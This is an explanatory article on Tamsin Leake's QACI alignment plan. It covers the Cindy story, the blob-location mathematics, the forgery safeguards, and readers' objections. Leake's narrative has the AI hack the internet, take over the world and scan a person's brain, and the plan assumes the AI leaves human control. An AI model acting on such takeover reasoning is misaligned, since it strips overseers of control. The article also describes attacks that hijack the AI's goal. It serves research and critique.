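# Tamsin Leake's narrative explanation of the QACI alignment plan and its table of contents

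## What are the two posts, and what problem is QACI meant to solve?

Question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"), is a plan for giving a superintelligent AI a goal written entirely in mathematics. A particular person once read a file on a computer and sent back a reply, and the goal depends on what that person would have replied if the file had contained different text. Chaining many of these hypothetical exchanges would in effect give the person a very long time to think about what makes a future good, and the AI would act on their conclusion.

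Tamsin Leake, who devised the QACI plan, is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue goals that people would want them to have. In 2023 Leake published two posts that introduce the plan. One is a narrative explanation, a story that follows the plan from start to finish. The other is a table of contents that sorts the writings on QACI by topic, which Leake promised to keep up to date.

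In the same year, Leake founded Orthogonal to work on the plan. Theanouncement post, *Orthogonal*, describes the group as a European non-profit devoted to agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have and pursue a goal. QACI was its "foremost agenda for the moment", and Leake expected significant progress within months to years. When other AI organizations slowed down to allow more time for research, Orthogonal meant to do that research. Leake also planned to be careful about publishing anything that might help others build more dangerous AI, and thought unlisted posts a reasonable default. The index therefore covers what Leake chose to make public, which may not be everything the group wrote.

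### Why write the goal in mathematics?

Leake, posting as carado on 5 May 2023, gave the reasons in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. The approach splits alignment into two jobs. The first is to write a formal goal, meaning one stated entirely in mathematics, with no words for the AI to interpret. The goal must be one that makes the world go well if something powerful pursues it. The second job is to build an AI that takes a formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it in the sort of world we probably live in. QACI is a candidate for the first job only.

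Such a goal is usually a utility function, which rates each possible outcome with a number for how good it is. An AI with a utility function looks for actions that lead to highly rated outcomes. Leake's early versions of QACI aimed for a utility function, while the later mathematics rates actions instead.

Leake sees the main rival approach as finding the concept inside a trained model that stands for something people care about, then tying the AI's goal to that concept. Leake thinks this fails because a model's concepts belong to its ontology, the set of categories into which it divides the world, and the ontology changes as the AI learns. Suppose the goal refers to the model's internal concept of a person. If the AI rewrites itself and divides the world differently, the old concept may match nothing, or match something the AI's makers never intended. The next version of the AI may not inherit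 the goal at all. Leake thinks a formula avoids this because its meaning does not depend on how any particular AI thinks.

Leake therefore wants a goal that is "eventually aligned", meaning that it gives good results from some level of capability onward, however capable the AI becomes. A goal tied to present concepts, by contrast, works up to some level and then fails. To test a goal, Leake imagines giving it to an oracle with unlimited computing power and asks whether the oracle's actions would be desirable. If they would, the remaining task is to build a limited AI whose guesses come close enough. Leake cares about very high capability because, in this plan, the AI has to leave human control and improve itself enormously to save the world.

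A drawback of this approach is that an AI not yet clever enough to work out what its goal implies might destroy everything of value before realizing that it shouldn't. Leake lists this as an open problem under the name "continuous alignment". The builders would have to make sure that the AI is already clever enough to avoid this when they launch it.

Readers of the post objected to the mathematics itself. One wrote that their own morality depends on fuzzy recognition of features, which no simple formula can capture, so a formula that fails for their own decisions would hardly work for an AI. This objection mostly doesn't apply to QACI, whose formula describes how to find a person's files and relies on that person for moral judgment, though it would be a strong objection to writing ethics down as equations. The difficulty returns at the last step, because the imagined person's final answer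 has to be a piece of formal mathematics. Leake is betting that someone with a vast amount of time to think could write it.

Another reader replied that any part of an AI's ontology can drift, including the foundations of mathematics, which philosophers still argue about, and concluded that alignment has to be a continuous process. The example seems weak, because people who disagree about foundations still agree on most calculations. The worry is stronger when the formula has to refer to physical things. If the goal concerns diamonds, the formula must pick out diamonds under whatever physics turns out to be true. Someone on the Orthogonal side conceded this, and called maximizing diamonds a harder problem than alignment. They considered QACI's target easier, because it consists of pieces of data with a causal link to a human. A long random string of bits is still the same string if physicists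 revise their account of matter. The mathematics must still find that string in the world, and much of the later work on QACI is about whether it can do so reliably.

A third objection concerned the kind of AI the plan assumes. Leake expects "strong agents pursuing a coherent goal" and grants that current systems are nothing like this. Leake's explanation is that in worlds where somebody built such an agent without aligning it, everyone died, so nobody is left to see it. One commenter called this an unverifiable claim about other branches of the multiverse. Even if it is true, it explains only why we haven't met such agents, not why a generally capable AI would be one.

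Leake answered the complaint that a new kind of AI could not arrive in time by writing, "Yes, we still mostly die." In Leake's view, the plan would not save more than half of possible worlds, "or maybe even >10%", but it accounts for most of the worlds that get saved at all. This is a strong claim about every rival approach, and Leake gave no calculation for it or for the percentages.

### From PreDCA to the formalization

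QACI began as an alternative to PreDCA, a scheme by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. In PreDCA, the AI identifies its user mathematically, as an agent that came before it, and then infers the user's utility function. Leake drew inspiration from PreDCA but did not build QACI on it, because it seemed hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture the part of the user's mind whose utility function we would want.

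Leake's first proposal replaces the inference with a question and an answer. The AI's program creates a large random text file, the question, and sends it to a user at a computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The program does nothing else until the answer arrives, and then starts to pursue a goal. That goal depends on what answer the user would have sent if the question had contained different text. Leake calls each such counterfactual exchange a query.

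The random file serves only to mark a spot in the world where the AI can imagine another text, such as a request for a utility function that represents human values. The answer to one query can be included in the next, so a single real day yields a long chain of imagined days. The AI can guess what happens in these days rather than simulate each one in detail, using computing power where a better guess would help it pursue its goal.

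QACI takes one safeguard directly from PreDCA. The goal refers to a user who existed before the AI began to act, and whose real exchange is already over, so the AI cannot change the goal by persuading, deceiving or drugging that user. (Leake makes an exception for "weird acausal stuff", influence that does not run through ordinary cause and effect.) This also fixes the user's values in place, which Leake counts as an advantage. Leake suggested that a chain of queries could finish with a formula for human values such as "a highly refined version of PreDCA".

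The narrative retold this proposal in an easier form, and the index collected the related posts. Later in 2023, Leake and Julia Persson, her colleague at Orthogonal, published the full mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. Their version starts from basic set theory and, they believe, fills in most of the critical details. They recommend the narrative as an introduction but warn that it is "not entirely up to date". It is therefore a fair guide to the overall plan, though less reliable on the details.

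*An Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* is Leake's companion piece for readers who want the mathematics a step at a time. In it, characters from the anime series Evangelion work through the reasons for each part of the mathematics as it comes up. Readers evidently welcomed such help, since one made flashcards for the formalization and reported that somebody had found them easier to understand than the formalization itself.

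### What the index covers

The table of contents appeared on Leake's website and on the forum LessWrong. It has a short list of starting points, followed by eight groups of posts. Its only comment on LessWrong is an automated notice about the site's yearly review.

The first group contains overviews of QACI and progress reports, such as Leake's *the state of my alignment research*. A second group explains formal alignment and why anyone would want a mathematical goal. Leake's *clarifying formal alignment implementation* is on this subject.

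One group of posts covers blob location. A blob is a string of bits stored somewhere in the physical world, such as the question or the answer, and the posts discuss how a formula could find one inside a complete description of a universe. One of Leake's posts on the problem is titled *blob location*. The group on formalizing the goal covers how to combine all the pieces into a single definition. The version by Leake and Persson greatly extended an early attempt, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*.

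Another group presents QACI as a way to carry out a long reflection, an extended period of thinking about what is good before anyone does anything irreversible. The index links this with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The question here is whether such thinking would reach good conclusions. Unlike CEV, which starts from humanity, the first QACI proposal extrapolates a single user and mentions a group of people working together only as a possible extension.

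The posts on how a formally aligned AI would run over time address a different worry, that an AI with a sound goal could still change, copy itself or get corrupted. In a comment on this subject, Leake favoured a first AI that takes only one action, probably designing a sturdier successor that could maintain its own alignment.

The table of contents has a group for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true, because QACI depends on some metaethical view. The plan uses a person's considered values as the standard for the whole future. Someone who thinks moral truth is independent of what anyone wants would need a further reason to trust that standard.

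The last group gives Leake's view of alignment research as a field. That view is probably similar to the one in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, where Leake judged most attempts to manage what goes on inside current AI systems to be "net harmful when published".

No group of posts in the index is about building the AI that would pursue the goal. The posts on running over time come closest, but they start from an AI that is already formally aligned. The index follows the division of labour in Leake's theory, and nearly all the public work is on the goal.

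### Orthogonal after the posts

Orthogonal did receive funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which recommends grants on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, listed two grants to the group in the second half of that year: $275,000 as an early "speculation grant" and $438,000 through a sister programme, Lightspeed Grants. The total of $713,000 was substantial for a new group with a theoretical agenda.

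Orthogonal received its funding through Ashgro, a charity that handles money for small AI safety projects. According to Cause IQ's *Program areas at Ashgro*, which draws on the charity's tax filings, Orthogonal ran a fellowship with three fellows and three mentors and held a roughly two-week research retreat for eight people. It also produced 11 technical posts, including the formalization, and 10 posts on strategy. The fellowship dealt with outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal.

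There is less information about Orthogonal after that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants include none to Orthogonal, although they do include other work on agent foundations, such as the Agent Foundations Field Network. Orthogonal may not have applied, so this is weak evidence that the group has closed.

Leake's own case for carrying on appears in an undated comment. Leake argued there that whether alignment is hard is a logical fact that does not vary between timelines, so nobody can save only the timelines in which it is hard. This fits poorly with the May 2023 post's talk of saved worlds. In both the comment and the post, however, Leake concluded that the chance of alignment being hard is still large enough to make a plan for that case worth working on.

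## How does the plan run in Leake's story, and would the imagined reflection hold up?

The story follows a user called Cindy through one run of the plan in which everything goes well. Leake wrote it because many people were struggling to understand the original proposal, and presented it as one example of how QACI could succeed. The story leaves many assumptions unexplained and doesn't try to show that the plan is feasible. Leake hoped to collect readers' objections and answer them in a later post, and readers raised many in the comments.

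### Cindy and the two programs

Cindy knows how the whole scheme works, and Leake says it would fail if she didn't. She first runs a program, aligned-AI-part-1.exe, which uses her webcam and perhaps other sources to generate a gigabyte of random data. This data serves as the question, which the program stores on her computer and shows to her, for example in a text editor. Cindy then produces her answer.

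One reader thought a single exchange, with random data as the prompt, would reveal very little about how a person thinks. Leake replied that the files only show the AI where to find Cindy, and that it can then learn about her in other ways, such as asking her questions or scanning her brain.

A second program, aligned-AI-part-2.exe, launches AI₀, which improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. AI₀'s goal depends on what Cindy would have sent back if the question had been "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill a gigabyte. Leake calls the contents of that imagined file E. E is a mathematical expression, and AI₀ has to maximize whatever utility function it evaluates to. The shorthand for this is QACI("what should the utility function be?").

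At first the AI doesn't know what function E would return, but it can guess that the function may well have something to do with what the human in the room would want. If so, wrecking the world would probably destroy most of what the AI will later try to achieve, so it tries to avoid that while it finds out more.

AI₁, the more capable successor, needs computing power and data to improve these guesses. (In Leake's later Evangelion dialogue, AI₀ builds AI₁ with its only action.) In this story, AI₁ "very carefully hacks the internet, takes over the world", and perhaps prints nanobots and turns large uninhabited areas into computers. It also scans Cindy's brain. The takeover happens before AI₁ knows what Cindy would have wanted, so a lot depends on how good its early guesses are.

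AI₁ then works out what Cindy would have done. *all we need is a pointer* (2024), which defends QACI against the complaint that nobody could compute it, calls the story a good illustration of success. A footnote adds that a real AI₁ would probably converge on human values much faster, with little or no simulation. On this reading, the simulated Cindys define the target, and the AI may find a quicker way to reach it.

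### How one day becomes a long reflection

Nobody could write a good utility function for the universe in a day, and the first imagined Cindy doesn't try. Leake lets her return any expression that evaluates to a utility function, including one that contains another call to QACI, so she can write down her first thoughts and pass them to another version of herself.

A chain of three calls would go like this:

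1. Cindy reads "what should the utility function be?" Since she sees a sentence where she expected noise, she can infer that she is in an imagined exchange. She thinks for the whole interval and returns QACI(notes A), where notes A contain her first guesses about how to create a utopia.
2. The next call starts from the same Cindy at the same moment, with notes A on the screen. She remembers nothing of the first call, because in her past it never happened. She improves the guesses a little and returns QACI(notes B).
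3. The same Cindy again starts afresh, this time with notes B. She manages to finish the job and returns a utility function, U, instead of making another call.

The third call has the value U. The second Cindy's answer was simply the third call, so it also has the value U, and the same goes for the first:

QACI("what should the utility function be?") = QACI(notes A) = QACI(notes B) = U

The AI's goal is therefore U, although the first Cindy did not know what U would be. In the story, the chain can continue for as long as it takes some Cindy to return a finished mathematical object.

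All the calls cover the same interval, so if it is a day, every Cindy lives through the same date, and about 365,000 calls contain a thousand years of thought. This takes up no time in the real world, because the AI only has to estimate where the chain would end. Leake considers this a reason to do the repetition inside the imagined exchanges. Real researchers have only until "OpenAI or someone else kills everyone", while the imagined users can take as long as they like, provided no single step takes too long. A sceptical reader thought it would probably be better to work on the utility function outside a simulation, but accepted that simulating people might make sense if time was running out.

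A Cindy can return an expression that combines several calls, each of which can make more, so the calls can form a branching graph rather than a single line. In Leake's first proposal, a user might ask for fifty chains to consider the same question from fifty different starting prompts, then for one more chain to read all the results. The file could also contain a program that each user develops further, to pass knowledge along more efficiently. Nobody fixes the length or shape in advance. Leake later explained that each user decides whether to make one more call, make several, or hand over to an entirely different process of reflection.

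For this to work, Cindy's answer has to be able to refer back to her. In the later mathematics, the answer is a function that takes the current hypothesis about the world and her location within it. It can use these to find her again and put new text in front of her.

### The likeness to HCH

One commenter called the plan a minor variation on HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves. Each copy gets a smaller question and can consult further copies, so a huge tree of copies, each working briefly, might answer a question that none could answer alone. QACI also builds a long piece of thinking out of short bursts by one mind, and the commenter expected it to have largely the same problems.

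HCH usually appears in schemes that train a model to imitate a person from many examples, whereas QACI needs only one real exchange. But QACI requires an AI that reliably pursues the goal its makers give it, and a sound definition of what would have happened in a hypothetical case.

When someone asked why QACI didn't simply use a strong form of HCH, Leake replied that the basic setup has no AI in it. You could explain it to someone before the Industrial Revolution as a way to send messages to your past self at one fixed moment, with a little magic. If a better arrangement exists, the user can design it from inside, taking as much time as they want. This makes QACI very flexible, but the earliest calls have to work before the user has designed anything better.

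### Accidents, bad ideas and hostile AIs

A rare accident becomes more likely as the chain of calls gets longer. The commenter who brought up HCH imagined that, millions of calls in, Cindy goes for a walk and is hit by a truck, so no answer comes back. In another call, she drops a coffee cup on the keyboard and the AI interprets the resulting gibberish as a mathematical command. If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a chain of a million calls has about a 37% chance of finishing without an accident.

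Leake's answer was to use many Cindys at each step. A thousand of them could get slightly different versions of the question, and some kind of neural network could discard missing or garbled answers before passing on the rest. Only the start would depend on a small number of Cindys. This should protect the plan against accidents with trucks or coffee, which are unlikely to affect most of the thousand at once.

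It helps much less when the failures have a common cause. The thousand Cindys have the same mind and read nearly the same notes. If one of them thinks of something persuasive but wrong, the others will probably find it persuasive too and pass it on to their successors in the notes. Leake admitted to having no answer to "weird memes" taking over the graph, except that this seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. It's hard to see how anyone could estimate that likelihood, since nobody has ever exchanged notes with themselves for a thousand years.

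The same commenter also imagined that somebody in one of the simulated worlds builds a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal. The maximizer realizes it is in a simulation, breaks into the answer channel and returns an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible. The real AI would then adopt that goal. Leake conceded that this could happen and could only hope it never would on any simulated day. Leake first thought that a thousand Cindys checking one another might help, then added "but probly not", because the paperclip maximizer could hack them too.

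A short interval limits this danger somewhat. The imagined world is nearly the same as the real one until the question appears, so an outsider would have to be within a day or so of launching such an AI. But people who expect dangerous AI soon are most likely to use QACI, and they would probably use it when others were close to building one. Cindy could also cause the disaster herself, since she is doing alignment research with the notes of many predecessors and might run something she shouldn't.

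The commenter thought that six months of work by the whole alignment community would be more likely to succeed than a few hours by one person, but would worsen other problems. Hostile AI is presumably one of them, because outsiders would have far more time to build it.

### Can somebody who keeps forgetting solve alignment?

Even without accidents, Cindy might never find a good utility function. One reader questioned whether unlimited simulated time would be enough, since she loses her memory after every call and can keep only a gigabyte of data. Another replied that a gigabyte is a lot of text, about a billion letters or more with compression, and that the file could perhaps link to a wiki on the simulated internet. The wiki would need some extra mechanism, because each call restarts from the same moment and anything an earlier Cindy put online is gone.

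Reading time seems to be a tighter limit than storage. A billion letters is roughly 170 million words. Reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours, a Cindy with one day could get through 240,000 words, about 0.14% of a full file, and would have no time left to think. She would have to rely on summaries and trust that earlier Cindys had checked the parts she skipped. Dividing the work among branches would help, as it does for scientists now. Skill is harder to pass on, because a feel for a difficult subject can take years to develop and each Cindy gets only one interval.

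In the first proposal, Leake suggests extensions that would ease this, including longer intervals and teams of people. Leake also suggests a "supercalculator", which would let the imagined users have the AI run programs that need a lot of computation and send back the results.

The reader who defended the gigabyte fell back on the argument that, given infinite time, one of the Cindys will come up with something decent, as with monkeys at typewriters. But the other Cindys have to recognize it as decent, and it has to arrive before one of them returns a bad function by mistake. The reader acknowledged that the argument assumes someone of human intelligence can solve alignment at all, and that this assumption "is doing a lot of work".

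Leake later described a less demanding way to finish. If ranking whole worlds by a utility function is flawed, the users can return a function that favours building a superintelligent assistant that accepts correction and helps humans find a better scheme. Cindy would then not have to settle ethics, but she would still have to specify the assistant in mathematics, and nobody knows how to do that either.

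### The people inside the simulation

If AI₁ simulates Cindy in enough detail, the simulated Cindys may be conscious and have interests of their own. The commenter who thought of the truck also asked what happens to them once the AI has its answer. Alignment researchers call this worry "mindcrime". The commenter suggested telling the AI that deleting simulated people would probably go against its eventual goal, so that it would save them on disk and let them live in the utopia.

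Leake agreed, and added that the AI could recompute them later because the process is deterministic. If the user were Leake, those deaths would probably be acceptable anyway, as "not a big deal" compared with a better chance of saving the world.

Leake can accept this only on Leake's own behalf. A detailed simulation of somebody's day includes other people, such as the truck driver, who haven't agreed to it. The first proposal offers a more general safeguard. An AI that properly understands itself as part of the world would care about what happens in its own computations as much as about anything else, so if its goal is good, it will avoid harmful simulations. But the AI learns what Cindy values by estimating her replies, so it might run a harmful simulation before learning that she would object. If *all we need is a pointer* is right that the AI will hardly need to simulate anyone, most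 of this problem goes away.

### Whose values come out at the end?

Even if the reflection works and the last Cindy returns exactly what she would want after a thousand years of thought, everybody else has to live with the result. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has some protection against this. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most existing humans would share them. QACI has no such test. Leake acknowledges that it works only for one person or a small group, but thinks this is fine if they want everyone's values satisfied, because satisfying their own values would then mean satisfying humanity's.

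This depends on choosing the right person. In the comments on *all we need is a pointer*, a sceptic brought up Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud in the US. Did they have the wrong values, or the right values and poor judgment? If many people have the wrong values, QACI needs some way to pick a user who doesn't.

A defender of the plan was 60% confident that almost everyone would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough theory of how to make decisions. The defender admitted that if people's values would still differ, the only sure solution is to be the user yourself, but took comfort that the likely users were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The sceptic answered that people could also have called Bankman-Fried altruistic before the disaster.

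The sceptic wasn't comfortable with an AI maximizing even their own extrapolated values, because someone with control over the universe may not have the same values as they did in ordinary life. The young, idealistic Mao, for example, shouldn't have trusted the older one. Readers might look for a reply under the long reflection and metaethics headings of *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*. The sceptic complained that the table of contents seemed to offer no solution to a related problem, which Leake calls continuous alignment.

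Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI, pressed Leake on the same subject in the comments on Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), an essay about how to treat agents with different values. Dai argued that individuals and small groups have a poor record of solving morality alone, because they become overconfident or get stuck. Dai added that humanity as a whole is arguably the only group that has shown sustained progress in philosophy. Leake replied that the users needn't solve morality alone, since they can defer to others from inside the reflection.

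Dai doubted that they would still want to. Many seemingly idealistic people have refused to share power once they had it. Anyone who is sure they will defer later might as well defer at the start and avoid a conflict with everyone who doesn't trust them.

Leake wondered how many of those idealists had only been pretending. Unlike any real ruler, a sincere person inside QACI could also use the process to design a better one that is more likely to preserve or recover their original values. Many people would fail at this, but the plan needs only one person or group who would succeed. Leake thought there were plausibly a few at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Choosing the goal then becomes the much smaller problem of finding "someone smart and reasonable" whose values are likely to stay intact.

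Dai asked why Leake believed this and how one would convince sceptics that the person was truly altruistic and that reflection wouldn't corrupt them. Leake didn't answer in the thread. The idea of recovering lost values also has a weakness, because a Cindy whose values have drifted may not want the old ones back.

Dai also thought the conditions of the reflection might matter. Competition and the pursuit of status may have driven some moral progress in the past, and people in a completely safe environment might lose their motivation. Cindy works mostly with copies of herself, so she has little of the competition and disagreement that other thinkers get from rivals.

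The sceptic who mentioned Mao wanted to design a social process that most people could justifiably trust, then point the AI at it. QACI could partly achieve this by using a group instead of a single user. Somebody would still have to choose the members and get everyone else to accept the choice before the AI starts.

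## How does the mathematics find the right person in the right world?

The story assumes that the AI's goal can refer to Cindy's file, but a formula can't use her name or street address to pick it out. The mathematics that Leake and Persson published instead defines a search, through every universe that a computer could run, for one particular gigabyte of random bits. Nobody will ever carry out this search, because the AI only has to guess the result.

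### Universes as programs

A world hypothesis is a candidate description of how the universe starts and develops. Leake and Persson write each one as the input to a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum program. The input gives the starting state and the laws of physics. If our own physics is computable, at least one input reproduces it. They use a quantum machine because an ordinary computer might need exponentially more steps to simulate a world like ours. Some people think physics runs on real numbers with infinitely many digits. Leake replies that a program can keep recomputing such a universe to more and more digits, until nobody inside could tell the difference.

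Simple hypotheses get more weight. This follows the Solomonoff prior, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* defines as the set of all programs that print something without any input, weighted by the length of their descriptions. If a description of k bits gets weight 2^-k, every extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit description outweighs a 30-bit one by 1,024 to 1. Leake and Persson suggest a formula that squares this weight, which makes the ratio about a million to one. Without squaring, the weights would not add up to a finite total, because there are 2^k strings of k bits.

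Moments in a universe's history also get weights, which fall with the square of the number of steps the machine takes to reach them. A moment a million steps in therefore has about a trillionth of the weight of the first. Leake decided against halving the weight at every step because that moment would then have a weight of 2^-1,000,000, which Leake would count as not existing. Leake admits that the exact rule is partly arbitrary.

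How simple a hypothesis looks also depends on the machine that runs it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this a well-known problem and gives a common response, which is that different choices of machine converge as more data comes in. QACI works from a fixed stock of data, so the response helps only if that stock is large enough. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* lists this as one way the plan could fail, because odd details of how one encodes Turing machines might dominate the result.

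### Finding a file and replacing it

Leake's dialogue introduces blob location with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A world-state is simply a list of the living cells. Suppose that a four-bit file, 1011, sits in a row of cells somewhere on the grid, with a living cell for each 1. The method needs two programs, f and g:

1. f takes the whole grid and splits it into the file, 1011, and everything else, which Leake calls τ (tau).
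2. g takes τ and a different file of the same length, such as 0110, and builds a grid that contains 0110 instead.
3. f takes the new grid and has to return 0110 and the same τ as before. The pair counts only if this works for all sixteen possible four-bit files.

Many pairs of programs pass this test, so the formula in Leake and Persson gives each pair a weight. In words, it is roughly:

weight = simplicity of f and g × weight of the moment × average of (shared past ÷ running time)

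The average covers every file that could stand in for the original.

The simplicity term makes f locate the file in the world instead of constructing it. An f that constructed the file could read any gigabyte of memory and flip whichever bits it needed to turn that memory into the question. But it would have to contain a list of the flips, which is about as long as the question itself and would add billions of bits to f. An f that reads the real file needs only a description of where the file is and how the computer stores it. The simplicity term doesn't count τ, however large it is, and it counts any information that f and g share only once.

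Dividing by running time penalises programs that need enormous calculations to extract the file. When g replaces the file, it could also scramble the rest of Cindy's room, and the pair would still pass the test if f could unscramble it. The formula therefore also favours altered worlds that share much of their possible history with the real one.

In a deterministic world such as the Game of Life, this last score would usually be zero, because a grid with a few altered cells would never arise from the same start. In a quantum world it need not be zero, because on the many-worlds view every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. *QACI the problem of blob location causality* points out that if quantum noise produced the question, replacing the question might just mean finding the branch where the noise came out differently.

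The result is a weighted list of places where the blob might be and ways to replace it there. The same post imagines a 40% chance that the blob is in one place and a 25% chance that it is in another. The post's only commenter asked for a less abstract example, tied to measurable things. That seems fair, though Leake thought people could test such a scheme experimentally to some extent.

After g replaces the random file with "what should the utility function be?", the formula searches that world's future for an answer. In Leake's dialogue, the real user reads the file as soon as the computer generates it, and writes an answer only if the file doesn't look random. The formula therefore has to identify an answer in an imagined world without a real one to compare it with.

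Sharing information between the searches makes this easier. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe how computers on Earth store data, and another 50 to say which stretch of memory to read and when. Finding the question and answer separately would take 1,100 bits, but sharing the general description would reduce that to 600. This makes the formula more likely to find the answer the same way it finds the question, as a file on a similar machine.

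### Why random data doesn't stop a forger

A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the chance that another random gigabyte matches Cindy's is one in 2^8,000,000,000, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had produced a random gigabyte every nanosecond since the Big Bang, there would have been fewer than 10^107 attempts, and the chance of a match would still be practically zero.

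This calculation applies only to files that arise independently of Cindy's, but anyone who can read her file can copy it. An AI launched a year later could fill the solar system with copies, each followed by an answer that suits the AI. *QACI the problem of blob location causality* assumes a worst case in which an AI fills almost everything in its reach with fakes made as easy as possible to find. Simplicity weights would then favour the fakes over the original, because Cindy's file is wherever her operating system happened to put it.

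The forger could also be an alien civilization in another part of our universe or in a different universe. To gain control over the AI that Cindy launches, it might simulate simple universes until it finds ours, read Cindy's file and stage the whole exchange with its own answer. When a commenter on the story raised this, Leake wasn't confident that the plan could stop it, but suggested that cryptography might help.

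Paul Christiano had already made a general argument of this kind about the Solomonoff prior. If simple universes contain intelligent agents, those agents might produce data to mislead anyone who reasons with simplicity weights. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes coming to take this argument more seriously, because the prior doesn't account for the fact that its user runs on a computer inside some universe, which may give an attacker an opening. It still expresses many reservations about whether the attack would work. The danger to QACI is therefore far from certain, but it can't be ignored, since one successful forger could set the goal of a superintelligence.

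### The safeguards

**Signing the answer.** Leake and Persson require each answer to begin with a signature, a string of 2^31 bits (about 270 megabytes) calculated from the answer and the question together. Without a signature to look for, the search would return whichever string was easiest to find, such as a long run of zeros. An arbitrary piece of memory has practically no chance of starting with the right signature. Because the question is part of the calculation, an answer to one imagined question can't pass for an answer to another.

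This works only if the wrong parties can't calculate signatures. Leake and Persson want a function that people can feasibly compute but the AI can't, even with "superintelligently clever tricks". It should also take longer to compute than the time available to the search programs, so that they can't produce signed answers themselves. One suggestion is a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to classical ones. They don't name a function that meets these conditions. Even if one exists, a different AI that had escaped into the world could get a quantum computer.

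Cindy should answer within about a week, while a later AI needs time to be built and to spread. So if the same answer appears at several moments, the formula keeps only the occurrences with the highest weight, normally the soonest after the question. A forger then gains little by making a million more copies of an answer.

A forger can still write a different answer, because the rule only compares appearances of the same answer. The later answer would have less weight, but the formula adds up answers that mean the same thing, so a forger might regain some of that weight by writing many versions that differ only in their spacing.

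The sketch of physics in Leake and Persson also defines the future loosely. As written, it counts any later state of the same universe as the future, even one on a branch that didn't descend from the earlier state. The signature depends on the question asked, so it should prevent some of the resulting confusion. Leake doesn't have "super strong confidence" in how this part fits together.

**Placing the question between two observations.** A random file contains no information about Earth, so Leake and Persson add two very large collections of data that do. These would probably include Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, a language model, the AI's code and a full explanation of QACI. The builders make one collection before the question and the other after it, but before they launch the AI. The formula finds the earlier collection, then searches its future for the question followed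 by the later collection.

This rules out worlds that contain the right file in the wrong setting. It should also rule out copies that an AI makes after its launch, unless the AI also forges the later collection and puts a fake question before it. The test of order checks that the later collection is more in the future of the question than the other way around. Leake calls this test "a bit hacky".

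Another idea is to replace the stored data with a way to look things up. The AI would treat the whole internet as one fixed mathematical object, and a program would fetch each part on request. A forger would then have to fake everything the AI might look up. Leake thinks this might help against aliens, but the dialogue concludes that the security risks probably make it unworkable, since the AI would be connected to the internet when the plan requires it to be isolated.

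### When the search still finds the wrong thing

Leake distinguishes naive mislocations, which happen by chance, from adversarial ones, which somebody causes on purpose. In a naive mislocation, the programs might treat unrelated particles as Cindy's file, or replace the file in a way that garbles the rest of the world. Leake hopes these errors skew the result in random directions and mostly cancel out, so that the correct locations determine it.

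Most of the garbled answers will disappear anyway, because the formula ignores any answer that doesn't parse as the right kind of mathematics. However, once it has found a question, it rescales the valid answers so that their weights add up to one. Leake did this so that a long and complicated reflection wouldn't lose influence just because its answer was hard to find. But if a wrong location yields a single piece of nonsense that parses, that nonsense gets all of the location's influence. Averaging can cope with this if the correct locations have a large share of the total weight, but Leake gives no estimate of that share. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* had already raised the concern that garbage might completely outweigh the correct locations.

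Adversarial errors won't cancel, because each forger pushes consistently for its own goal. Leake hopes the people inside the reflection will work out a decision theory that makes such attacks pointless, possibly with help from a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective. But if a forger has captured the search, those people may have little influence over the result.

Many-worlds physics might make forgery much easier. An alien that knew nothing about Cindy could generate a random gigabyte from quantum noise and attach its own answer, and in some branch the gigabyte would match hers exactly. That branch would be a tiny part of the alien's universe. But if Cindy's file came from quantum noise too, the branch in which she got that particular file is a similarly small part of ours, so rarity alone doesn't favour her branch over the alien's.

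The observations probably help, because Wikipedia is far from random, and an alien guessing it blindly would be at a huge disadvantage to a planet where people wrote it. But an alien that simulated planets like ours could guess much better. Leake leaves open whether aliens could forge any blob or observation the builders might choose, and asks for someone who understands physics better to find out.

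### Are the counterfactuals well defined?

Even if the search finds the right file in the right world, the formula could also be wrong about what would have happened if the file had been different. In the comments on the story, the alignment researcher Abram Demski asked how Leake dealt with counterfactuals being under-defined. If counterfactuals behave strangely, QACI probably will too, because it depends on increasingly strange ones.

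Leake replied that the formula might define the counterfactuals wrongly but wouldn't leave them under-defined. For example, it could pick out the wrong file or insert the new text in an unintended way. Leake also considered that the AI might at first guess badly about a correct formula, but Demski was concerned about the formula itself. The posts on the subject seemed speculative to Demski, and they relied on machinery that neither Demski nor Leake thought anyone had yet.

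The formalization came out later and supplies much of this machinery. Leake is right that it gives a definite result for each imagined question, at least once someone fills in the parts it leaves open. But that result may not be the one we mean when we ask what Cindy would have done. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* illustrates the gap with the example of adding a cloud to the sky. Sometimes you can just add it while nobody is looking, but usually there are many physical ways to make the change, or none that matches what you had in mind. QACI has one of the easier cases, because it changes the bits before Cindy sees them. Physical strangeness also doesn't build up over a long chain of calls, because every call restarts from the same moment and only the text differs.

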